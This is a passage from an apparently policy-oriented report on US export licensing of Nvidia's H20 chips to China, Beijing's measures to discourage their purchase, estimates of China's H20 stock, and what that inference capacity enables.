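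Moolenaar also rejected the comparison with Nvidia's better chips. He argued that officials should compare the H20 with the chips that Chinese companies could buy at home in large numbers. That comparison is better for judging what the sales add to China's capabilities, because a chip can be fourth best in the United States and still be much better than anything else a Chinese buyer can get.

He wanted a briefing by August 8 that also covered how many H20s the department expected to license, who would receive them, and how it would keep the chips from the Chinese military. He also asked whether it would review applications under a presumption of denial or case by case, so even the chairman of a congressional committee on China apparently did not know which standard applied.

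### The first licenses and the 15 percent share

The government began to review applications in late July, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and in August it granted licenses for some Chinese customers. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses. The arrangement followed a meeting between Huang and Trump. The government's share would be $1,800 on an H20 priced at $12,000 and $2.4 billion on $16 billion of orders.

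Nvidia described the arrangement more cautiously in its August filing, which said officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told Bloomberg that the company already had licenses and did not have to pay until she saw "a true regulatory document", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*. Nvidia may have made an informal promise, but by late August it clearly did not consider itself legally bound to pay.

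The constitutional objection is that the share looks like a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, but in *United States v. United States Shoe Corporation* (1998), the Supreme Court held that such a fee must fairly match the exporter's use of the service. It struck down a harbor charge on exports because the charge was based on the value of the cargo. Fifteen percent of revenue is similarly unrelated to the cost of reviewing a license application.

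The arrangement may also conflict with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers and prohibits fees in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. If a company can get a license only by promising a share of its sales, the payment is hard to distinguish from such a fee.

The government could defend the arrangement by calling the payments voluntary, but this is unconvincing if Nvidia would not have received the licenses without them. It could also argue that the share is a charge on later sales, not on the application. That argument's success would depend on how broadly the courts read the statute. Its best answer to the constitutional objection may be that the clause protects only goods exported "from any State". TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia distributes a substantial portion of its products from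 Hong Kong, so an H20 might reach a Chinese customer without entering the United States. This would not answer the statutory objection, which does not depend on where the goods come from.

The share is also difficult to reconcile with the reason for the April letter. BIS may require a license under that part of section 744.23 only because of an unacceptable risk. A payment does not reduce that risk, because an H20 adds the same computing power to a supercomputer whether or not the US government receives $1,800 for it. Fortune (2025) reported at the end of August that Bessent and other officials nevertheless presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

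Nvidia warned investors that a demand for part of its revenue could lead to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay. The government does not appear to have ever put its 15 percent share of H20 revenue into legal form, and Nvidia does not mention it when describing the H20 licenses in its report for the quarter to July 26, 2026. For the H200, the government collects money through a tariff instead. The licenses require an inspection in the United States, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the country and pay 25 percent. This is formally a tax on imports, so it is less vulnerable to the objection that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

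The legal dispute had little practical effect on the H20. Nvidia had shipped no H20s under the new licenses by August 27, 2025, and it later reported that it could not sell its remaining stock because the Chinese government restricted the sales.

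## How Beijing discouraged purchases

Chinese officials publicly questioned the H20's security and privately told companies to avoid it, though China never announced a ban. Nvidia did not receive the orders it expected.

Informal pressure works because large Chinese technology companies depend on officials for permits and public contracts. A letter in which officials ask why a company prefers an American chip can be enough to stop an order. This approach also suits the government because officials can apply it to some buyers and not others, or drop it without admitting a change of policy, and foreign governments have no published rule to challenge. The US government had some of the same flexibility in April, when it halted H20 exports with a letter to Nvidia.

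Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. The table lists the evidence for each of the main measures.

| Measure | Date | Agency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summons over security | July 31, 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China | The agency's public statement |
| Notices against buying the H20 | July and August 2025 | Several, according to press reports | Unnamed sources; Nvidia's filings support the general claim |
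| Preliminary antitrust finding | September 15, 2025 | State Administration for Market Regulation | The agency's public statement |
| Customs checks | Reported in October 2025 | Customs | Unnamed sources |
| Chinese chips only in state-funded data centers | Reported in November 2025 | Not named | Unnamed sources |

### The summons and the alleged backdoor

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia 17 days after the company announced that Washington would let it sell the H20 again. According to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025), the agency asked for an explanation and supporting documents, citing laws on network security, data security and personal information. It was concerned about "backdoors", hidden ways for someone other than the owner to get into a system. The summons carried no penalty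 and required no proof, but it still served as a warning to every potential buyer.

The agency gave two grounds, neither based on a test of an H20. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it said that US lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

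Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May 2025 that would have the Commerce Department require location checks on export-controlled AI chips, according to *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, a Chinese-language report by the German broadcaster DW. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) mentions a similar proposal by Representative Bill Foster, meant to prevent smuggling. It also mentions that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released a week before the summons, recommended exploring location checks.

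In a fairly simple location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The check reveals the chip's rough location but doesn't let the server read the owner's data or stop the chip. Remote shutdown requires another mechanism, such as software that disables the chip unless it regularly receives permission to continue.

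The proposals are weak evidence of a backdoor in the H20, because none of them was law and Nvidia had been selling the chip since 2024. If anything, a bill to require a function suggests that existing chips lack it or that nobody uses it for this purpose. But the proposals did give Chinese buyers a reason to worry about later chips. Nvidia has warned investors that Washington might require mechanisms that disable a chip in an unauthorized location, and that these could make its products less secure.

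Nvidia immediately denied the allegation, telling China Daily that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Ma, 2025, *Nvidia responds to security summoning*). The denial cannot settle the matter, because outsiders can hardly inspect the chips' tens of billions of transistors and closed software. But the burden of proof lies with those who allege a backdoor, and the Chinese agency published no technical evidence of one.

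### Notices to companies

Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20. The authorities objected most strongly to state enterprises or private companies using it for government or national security work. Press reports that month also said officials had asked companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips.

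A company can answer such a question and still place its order, but it will have to defend the decision later if the chip causes trouble or officials decide it should have bought a Chinese one. Waiting is safer, especially for a company that already owns many H20s.

Nobody has published the notices, so their exact wording and legal force are unknown. Nvidia's filings make the notices' existence more credible, because the company would risk lawsuits if it misled investors. In its report for the quarter to July 26, 2026, Nvidia wrote that the Chinese government had discouraged customers from "purchasing, importing, or using" its data-center products, including those designed to comply with US rules. But it did not say which agencies were responsible, and it had an interest in attributing its lost sales to politics.

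### Customs, public money and technical standards

Customs officers can slow imports without a new ban by opening shipments, checking that products match their descriptions and asking for more documents. These delays can keep buyers from finishing their servers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that China had sent teams of officers to major ports for strict checks on chips. At first, the officers were checking that companies had stopped ordering Nvidia's products for China. Later they also looked for smuggled chips that US rules barred from the country.

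In November 2025, Reuters reported that new guidance required data centers that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on those further along. The guidance covered the H20. The government could attach these conditions to its funding without restricting imports, but they did not apply to data centers that companies such as ByteDance built with their own money. The notices and customs checks mattered more for those projects.

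China could also use technical standards to discourage purchases. According to Nvidia, a Chinese agency has announced a plan that endorses standards for new and renovated data centers, based on a chip's computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 does especially badly on the second measure, with only about an eighth of the H100's computing power per unit of bandwidth. If China sets a minimum between the two chips' values, it will exclude the H20 because of the same imbalance between computing power and bandwidth that Nvidia created to satisfy the US limits. The H20 also does badly on the first measure. To match the H100's performance per watt, it would have to run on about 15 percent of the H100's power, which is implausible for a chip with the same large die and slightly more memory.

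Nvidia describes these standards as a future risk because Beijing could apply them so strictly that no Nvidia chip Washington permits could meet them. The standards do not explain the loss of H20 sales in 2025.

China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on certain conditions. Chan (2025), in *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*, reported that on September 15, 2025, Chinese regulators announced a preliminary antitrust finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions. Nvidia later said the regulators reasoned that by following US export rules, it had offered Chinese customers degraded products and so discriminated against them. On this view, selling the H20 instead of the H100 was itself an offense, although US law left Nvidia no choice. The finding did not forbid anyone to buy an H20, but it gave Beijing another way to put pressure on Nvidia.

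### Why Beijing turned the chip away

Chinese officials publicly cited security concerns, which fits the reported emphasis on government work, where a backdoor would do the most harm. Security explains less well why Beijing let its leading AI companies import the more powerful H200 in 2026. Beijing probably would not have done so if it had believed that Nvidia's chips let Americans spy on their owners or switch them off.

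Dependence on the H20 was a broader security concern, even if the chip had no backdoor. Washington had cut off the H20 with a single letter in April and could do so again, leaving any company that relied on it without further supply. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes the Chinese government as wary of this American control over its supply of advanced chips.

Buying Chinese chips reduces that dependence and also supports the companies that make them. The best evidence for this motive concerns the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report by The Information that, in July 2026, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for inference. If officials already thought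 this way in 2025, the H20 was the Nvidia chip they had least reason to admit, because it performs well at inference.

That inference about 2025 rests on a second-hand report from a year later, and Chinese buyers still seem to need foreign inference chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards by October 2026, according to AsiaOne, worth over $35 billion at list price. These cards are less powerful and comply with US rules. Beijing may not let them in, but the size of the orders shows that companies and officials can want different things.

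A third explanation is that Lutnick's remarks in mid-July offended Beijing. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese officials had found them insulting, including his comment about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The summons and the notices followed within four weeks of the remarks, which suggests a connection, but resentment alone is unlikely to have kept the restrictions in place for more than a year or extended them to a different chip.

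The measures also coincided with trade negotiations. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, notes that the summons came days after talks in Stockholm, and Chan reports that the antitrust finding came during another week of talks. If American negotiators regarded the H20 as a concession, Beijing could reduce its value by showing that China didn't need the chip, and ask for something better. In December, Washington agreed to sales of the H200, a stronger chip. But Beijing then held back most of the H200s as well, so a stronger chip was probably not all it wanted.

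Beijing's wish to depend less on American chips best explains the restrictions, because it accounts for both their duration and the exceptions for training. Lutnick's remarks and the negotiations may have determined when Beijing acted and how publicly.

### The collapse of H20 sales

Nvidia expected to sell large numbers of H20s when Washington reversed its decision. Reuters, cited by DW, reported in late July 2025 that the company had ordered 300,000 from TSMC. At $12,000 each, they would have brought in $3.6 billion. Around August 21, The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers, including Amkor, which packages chips, and Samsung, which makes memory, to stop work on the H20. Nvidia did not confirm the details, saying only that it constantly managed its supply chain to suit market conditions.

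A week later, Nvidia left the H20 out of its sales forecast but said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the quarter to October 26 if the geopolitical issues eased, according to VectorShift, a site that summarizes earnings calls. The issues did not ease, and in its filing for that quarter Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 revenue to date under the new licenses, as summarized by Game Industry Library (2025). That is 2.5 percent of the low end of Nvidia's range. At the same average price, $50 million is about 4,200 chips, enough for roughly 520 servers.

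Kress told investors that sizable orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and "the increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). The mention of competition implies that some buyers might have chosen Chinese chips even without official pressure. Nvidia had a motive to stress this, because strong Chinese competition is one of its main arguments against US export controls. In a 2026 passage about its unsold H20s, the company blamed Chinese government restrictions and did not mention competition. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, almost 100 times as much as in the quarter Kress was discussing. Both causes probably contributed, but competition alone can hardly explain such an abrupt fall.

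### Limited permission for the H200

Beijing treated the H200 somewhat more generously. Washington began to license it in February 2026, but on July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told Congress that "very few" had been shipped. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that his statement covered mainland China and Hong Kong. Nvidia had already taken a charge of $0.4 billion for H200 inventory and purchase commitments.

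Deliveries increased during the summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware on August 19 (*First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had to approve each purchase. US licenses allowed some companies up to 100,000 chips, about ten times what ByteDance and Tencent each received. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of the rest outside the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run so many.

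By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, AsiaOne reported. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Prices were this high even with so many chips just across the border, so the shortage came from Beijing's limits rather than weak demand.

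Nvidia's sales to China under US licenses developed as follows:

| Quarter | Licensed data-center chips sold to China |
|---|---|
| To October 26, 2025 | About $50 million, all H20s |
| To July 26, 2026 | Less than $0.9 billion |
| To October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion |

The July figure is an upper limit because Nvidia said only that shipments to China of its Hopper chips, which include the H20 and H200, made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-center revenue. The $2.4 billion exceeded the company's plans, which in August had assumed no revenue from data-center processors in China for that quarter.

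On a call on November 17, 2026, Kress announced the $2.4 billion and said Nvidia had stopped the shipments. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. Huang had resigned the week before, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reported heightened scrutiny of the company's Chinese business, so American politics may have played a part. But Nvidia had little reason to send more chips anyway, because 600,000 were already waiting for Beijing's approval.

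### Whether the $2.4 billion included H20s

Kress referred to licensed "Hopper" products and did not say how much of the total came from each of the two chips. Nvidia had held licenses for some H20 sales since August 2025, so she could have been referring to both.

Other statements suggest that the shipments were all H200s. Three days later, a company spokesperson told reporters that they were limited shipments "under the H200 program", as quoted in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia's August filing puts H200s shipped under license at less than 1 percent of data-center revenue and gives the same figure for all Hopper products shipped to China, as if the two were the same. The filing also says that the attempt to sell the remaining H20s had failed. H20s could make up much of the $2.4 billion only if Beijing started admitting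 them between August and October 2026, and the reports from those months mention only H200s.

The $2.4 billion could plausibly have come from H200s alone. A year earlier, an eight-chip server had cost about two million yuan, or some $35,000 per chip including the rest of the server. If Nvidia received $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s, the equivalent of eight companies buying 10,000 each. It would also pay for 200,000 H20s at $12,000 each, so a mixture is possible. But the H20's share was probably zero or close to it, in which case the $50 million from 2025 would be nearly all that Nvidia earned from the H20 in China after Washington allowed its sale again.

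## How many H20s China has and what they make possible

Chinese companies have bought about 1.45 million H20s, nearly all of them before the United States halted exports in April 2025. Together, these chips equal roughly 217,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but 1.7 million in memory bandwidth, so people who agree on the number of chips can still disagree widely about how much they matter.

### Estimating the stock

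Nvidia reports revenue and seldom says how many chips of each kind it has sold. The most detailed estimate for the H20 comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database by a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware, assigns part of it to each chip and divides by a typical price:

- Number of H20s = computing revenue × H20 share ÷ price per chip

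Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the H20 made up about 13 percent of this, because China brought in about that share of Nvidia's revenue. It estimates the chip's average price at $12,200. Those figures imply sales of 1.09 million H20s. Epoch AI's more detailed calculation, by calendar quarter, gives 0.96 million for 2024, partly because it counts January 2025 in the following year.

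The estimate for early 2025 is firmer because Nvidia disclosed H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter ending April 27, leaving only the price uncertain. At Epoch AI's range of $10,000 to $13,000 per chip, that is 354,000 to 460,000 chips.

| Estimate | Period | H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts cited by Reuters | Shipped in 2024 | about 1 million |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by Somala | Produced in 2024 | over 1 million |
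| Epoch AI | Sold in 2024 | 0.96 million |
| Epoch AI | Sold from January 2024 to September 2025 | 1.50 million |

The last figure is the sum of seven quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's data. Adding up the low and high ends of the quarterly ranges gives 1.2 to 1.9 million. This wide range is reasonable because a wrong price would push most of the quarterly estimates in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out and the range would be narrower.

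The total includes some chips that never went to China. In mid-2025, Nvidia sold H20s to a customer outside China for about $500 million according to Epoch AI, or about $650 million according to Quartz. At $11,400 each, that is 44,000 to 57,000 chips, and subtracting them leaves about 1.45 million.

The estimates for 2024 agree closely, but they are not independent, because Epoch AI considered the analysts' figures of one million chips and $12 billion when it chose its price range. If the typical price was $15,000 per chip, all the estimates based on $12,000 are about a quarter too high.

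IFP wrote in April 2025 that roughly one million H20s were in China. That estimate is closer to the total at the end of 2024, because Nvidia sold about 400,000 more in the quarter when exports stopped. Epoch AI's figures count chips when Nvidia delivers them, which may be weeks or months before anyone switches them on, and include chips that have since failed.

### Arithmetic or bandwidth

| Measure | One million H20s equal | 1.45 million H20s equal |
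|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 150,000 H100s | 217,000 H100s |
| Output in a busy service running DeepSeek's models | about 330,000 H100s | about 475,000 H100s |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 million H100s | 1.73 million H100s |
| Memory capacity | 1.2 million H100s | 1.74 million H100s |

The second row applies the roughly threefold difference between the published tests of H20s and H100s. The other rows follow from the specifications, assuming every H20 is the original version with 96 gigabytes of memory. Some have 141, so the memory figures are probably a little low.

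In its paper, IFP described the $16 billion order for 1.33 million H20s as more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster, which had 200,000 chips. That comparison is by number of chips. Colossus used H100s, according to a footnote, so the order was about equal to it in arithmetic performance and about eight times as large in memory bandwidth.

Most published totals measure chips by their arithmetic speed. Epoch AI converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, but acknowledges that this is an imperfect guide to real performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but gives the H20 as an example of its shortcomings, calling the chip arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models.

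Arithmetic is the right measure for pre-training, and bandwidth is the right one for generating answers for a few users at a time. For a large commercial service, the second row of the table is the best guide, at least with DeepSeek's models. The H20s' value in that row is about twice their value by arithmetic and little more than a quarter of their value by bandwidth.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. China's stock of H20s hardly grew in that time, so those chips' share of the world total fell by more than three quarters on the new index, compared with about three fifths in 8-bit computing power. Judging chips by inference therefore doesn't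 always make the H20 look better.

### The H20's share of China's computing power

ChinaTalk added up the chips available to Chinese companies, including those they rent in other countries. Its ranges are meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s | 224,000 | | 8% |
| Other legally bought foreign chips | 239,000 | | 8% |
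| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Measured by arithmetic speed, the H20s make up about half of the legally bought foreign computing power in China and 12 percent of all the computing power there. If every other chip in the country had the same ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed as an H100, the H20s would provide about half of China's total memory bandwidth. The true share is probably lower, because several of the Chinese chips in the count are as slow at arithmetic as the H20 and may also have a higher ratio than the H100.

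The total is very uncertain. A separate estimate for ChinaTalk, based on how much computing power Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million, but the newsletter considers it accurate only to within a factor of ten. The newsletter raised its estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single case. The rented chips are the largest item and the hardest to count, and the estimate predates the November 2026 US rule on remote access.

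Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary with what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put the share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch's newer estimate, about 10 percent, uses customs records to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022 and includes chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's estimate, which includes rented chips, is about 14 percent.

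By any of these counts, China's H20s provide a small share of the world's total arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a single data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, run by Amazon for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. That is more than three times the computing power of all of China's H20s.

### What 1,000 servers can do

Ant Group's published speeds make it possible to work out how many people a given number of H20s can serve. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers with eight H20s each, all running DeepSeek-R1. In Ant Group's test, each prefill server read 16,500 tokens per second. At the middle level of service, with less than 50 milliseconds per token, each decode server handled 256 requests at once and wrote 5,400 tokens per second. If every request has a 4,096-token prompt, as in the test, and a 1,000-token answer, the calculation is:

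1. A prefill server reads 16,500 ÷ 4,096 = 4.03 prompts per second.
2. A decode server finishes 5,400 ÷ 1,000 = 5.4 answers per second.
3. Each decode server therefore needs 5.4 ÷ 4.03 = 1.34 prefill servers to supply it, so the company uses 573 servers for prefill and 427 for decode.
4. The decode servers write 427 × 256, or about 109,000, answers at the same time and finish about 2,300 per second.

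At any moment, most people using a chatbot are reading or typing, not waiting for text. If each sends a question every five minutes, the 1,000 servers can support about 690,000 people at once.

China's 1.45 million H20s would fill about 181,000 servers. At the same rate, these could generate nearly 20 million answers at once and 36 billion a day, or about 26 for every person in China. This is an upper limit, because demand falls at night, some chips are always out of service, and companies also use H20s for training and other work. Still, the H20s alone could give most of the population access to a capable chatbot.

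Longer reasoning uses up this capacity quickly, because a model may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. The table shows the effect of generating ten times as many tokens per request on the same 1,000 servers.

| | 1,000 tokens per answer | 10,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill servers | 573 | 118 |
| Decode servers | 427 | 882 |
| Answers in progress | 109,000 | 226,000 |
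| Answers finished per second | 2,300 | 480 |

The number of finished answers falls to about a fifth rather than a tenth, because the company can move most of its prefill servers to decode. The second column is somewhat optimistic, since decode slows as the text gets longer. Each answer would take about eight minutes.

The first column gives a rough idea of how many agent tasks the servers could complete. About 80 percent of the tokens in that example are input, close to the 77 and 86 percent that Gao and colleagues measured for agents. If an agent needs 50 steps like the one in the example to finish a task, 1,000 servers could complete about four million tasks a day. The real number would be lower, because an agent's conversation grows with every step and requires more memory and arithmetic.

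### Why inference capacity matters in itself

Serving more people is mainly a commercial advantage. In his March 2025 essay, Somala argued that inference capacity also affects how good a country's AI is and how fast it improves, citing reasoning models, agents and automated research.

Reasoning models give better answers with more computation per question. The effect is easiest to calculate when a program can check the answers. If a model solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. A country with enough chips for 20 attempts per problem can then solve most problems of this kind with a model that usually fails on a single attempt. Repeated attempts help much less when there is no reliable way to check the answers, and they don't help at all if the model never finds the right one.

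Somala also described a cycle in which synthetic data from reasoning models improves the underlying model, which then becomes a stronger reasoning model and produces better data. Agents further increase demand for inference because they keep running for as long as a task lasts.

The largest claim, made by Somala, is that automated research could turn even a small initial advantage in inference into a decisive lead. A laboratory with more inference capacity can run more AI systems as researchers in parallel and explore more ideas. Somala argued that early discoveries would then help these systems choose better research directions.

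That conclusion is the weakest part of the argument because, by Somala's own account, automated AI research needs both inference to run the researchers and training computation to carry out the experiments they propose. If a laboratory doubles its number of AI researchers but not its capacity for experiments, many of the proposals must wait. Better researchers can get more from each experiment, which eases the problem but doesn't remove it. A country with many H20s and few strong chips would therefore gain less from automated research than one with both. The gain would be larger in fields where a computer can check ideas with little computation, such as mathematics and much of software development.

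Somala thought China was well placed to benefit. Many of the large clusters that Chinese companies announced in 2023 were groups of disconnected chips, which are poor for training a large model but adequate for running many copies of one. He also argued that Chinese developers were unusually efficient, estimating that DeepSeek-R1 cost about a twenty-seventh as much to run as OpenAI's o1. If China had a fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference.

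The arithmetic is correct, but the software advantage would have to last to keep offsetting the difference in hardware. A comparison of two models in early 2025 is weak evidence about two countries over several years, and DeepSeek published its model and many of its methods, so American companies could use them too. Once both sides have the same software, it no longer offsets the difference in hardware. Somala partly anticipated this by suggesting that Chinese laboratories might keep later breakthroughs to themselves.

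His more general point, that inference capacity would become scarce, has held up well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that the shortage will be worst for agents that work with long texts, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper models. If that is right, a chip shortage in China would do little to stop ordinary chatbots and mainly limit how many advanced agents Chinese companies can run.

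Somala also warned that restrictions on inference chips take a long time to have an effect, because old chips stay useful longer for inference than for training. Consistent with this, engineers were still using the H20 to serve DeepSeek's newest large model in 2026, more than a year after the United States halted exports.

### Surveillance and military use

After Washington reversed its decision in July 2025, twenty former national security officials and experts wrote an open letter to the Commerce Department. According to The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia’s H20 chip will aid China’s military AI*, they called the chip "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" and warned that it would support autonomous weapons, surveillance and faster battlefield decisions. They also argued that it outperformed the H100 at inference, which is true only under some conditions.

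Nvidia called the criticism "misguided" and said the H20 would "not enhance anyone's military capabilities" but would help the United States win over developers worldwide.

Nvidia's denial is too sweeping, because a server that summarizes business reports can also summarize intercepted messages. The company could reasonably say that most buyers are commercial, or that the Chinese military could use other chips, but the H20 would still be useful to an army. The officials warn about what the chip could do, and the passages that The Decoder quotes do not identify any Chinese weapon or military unit that uses it.

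The danger also differs among the uses listed in the letter. An H20 draws up to 400 watts and sits in a data center, so a small drone that has to recognize targets without a radio link would need a different chip on board. H20s could help develop the drone's software, for example by running simulations. They are directly useful for analyzing intelligence and planning operations, which armies can do in a data center.

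Surveillance of written messages would take few chips. Suppose 1.4 billion people each send ten messages a day, averaging 50 tokens per message, for a total of 700 billion tokens. At Ant Group's prefill speed, one H20 server can process about 1.4 billion tokens a day. About 500 servers could therefore process every message with a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, provided the model wrote only a brief verdict on each batch. Those servers would contain about 4,000 H20s, less than 0.3 percent of China's stock. A smaller model could do the first sorting with even fewer.

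The number of messages is an assumption, but the result would hold even if there were ten times as many. The government could find enough chips for such a program among those already in the country, so stopping further H20 sales would do little to prevent it. The same is probably true of most military planning and intelligence work. Limiting the number of chips matters more for work that can use almost any number of them, such as running millions of agents to search for weaknesses in foreign computer systems.

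The broader argument in the officials' letter, which this calculation doesn't address, is that the chips are part of the infrastructure China will use to modernize its military. A large commercial AI industry trains engineers, improves software and builds data centers, and the state can draw on all of these in a crisis. On this view, sales to a company like ByteDance matter even if the army never uses the chips. The argument is plausible, but it applies to almost any technology that strengthens China's economy, so it isn't enough by itself to determine which exports the United States should restrict.

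### Running a model that somebody else trained

Anyone who copies a finished model's weights, whether by legal download or theft, can skip training and needs only enough chips to run it. Controls on training chips therefore don't limit the use of a copied model. DeepSeek-R1 fits on a single server with eight H20s, so a government agency could run it for its own staff on about $100,000 worth of chips.

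Legal copying of model weights is already routine. Somala pointed out that American companies that release their weights help China overcome its disadvantage in pre-training, which makes inference capacity more important. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, since January 2026.

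Judging by that gap, a thief who stole the weights of a leading model would gain a lead of roughly four months over models that anyone can download, or longer if the developer had not yet released the stolen model. The thief would also have to write software to run a model whose design may be secret. To stay ahead, the thief would then have to steal the next model or train one, and training would again require strong chips.

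But a thief may be able to do serious damage in four months. A model does not have to still be the best a year later to be useful for finding weaknesses in a bank's software or a power grid. A thief could do more in that time by running more copies of the model, and a thief in China could run them on H20s.

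## Whether H20 sales hold back Chinese chipmakers

Supporters of H20 sales argue that China will find chips for inference either way, so the United States is better off if they come from Nvidia. They say a ban gives Huawei a protected market to grow in.

### The dependence argument

The argument's premise is that Chinese companies will buy an Nvidia chip if it is somewhat better than any made in China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted the United States to stay one step ahead of what China could build "so they keep buying our chips" (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025).

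Companies that buy Nvidia's chips keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which officially runs only on Nvidia hardware. Lutnick meant this when he talked about getting Chinese developers "addicted". In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang told investors that "the platform that wins the AI developers wins AI".

Each order that goes to Nvidia also leaves Huawei with less money for its next chip and fewer customers to find faults in its software. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said H20 sales could "deprive Huawei" of market share, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Wccftech quotes him as not wanting to "hand Huawei the entire Chinese market" when Nvidia could win much of it with a weaker chip. Huang added that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition at home strengthens them abroad.

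The argument usually ends with the claim that sales to China help fund American research. Colette Kress said on the same call that losing a market she expected to reach nearly $50 billion would seriously harm Nvidia's business and benefit its foreign competitors, but she did not make the claim about research.

Huang also told investors that the old assumption that China cannot make AI chips was "clearly wrong", which weakens the argument that H20 sales hold back Chinese chipmakers. If Chinese chips are good and plentiful, an H20 ban does China little harm, but buyers also have little reason to stay dependent on Nvidia. If they are poor or scarce, buyers will depend on Nvidia, but each H20 then adds a lot to what China can do. The argument is strongest between these two cases, when Huawei's chips are good enough to sustain its business if Nvidia is barred from selling, but not good enough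 to win the same orders in open competition.

### How firmly CUDA holds its users

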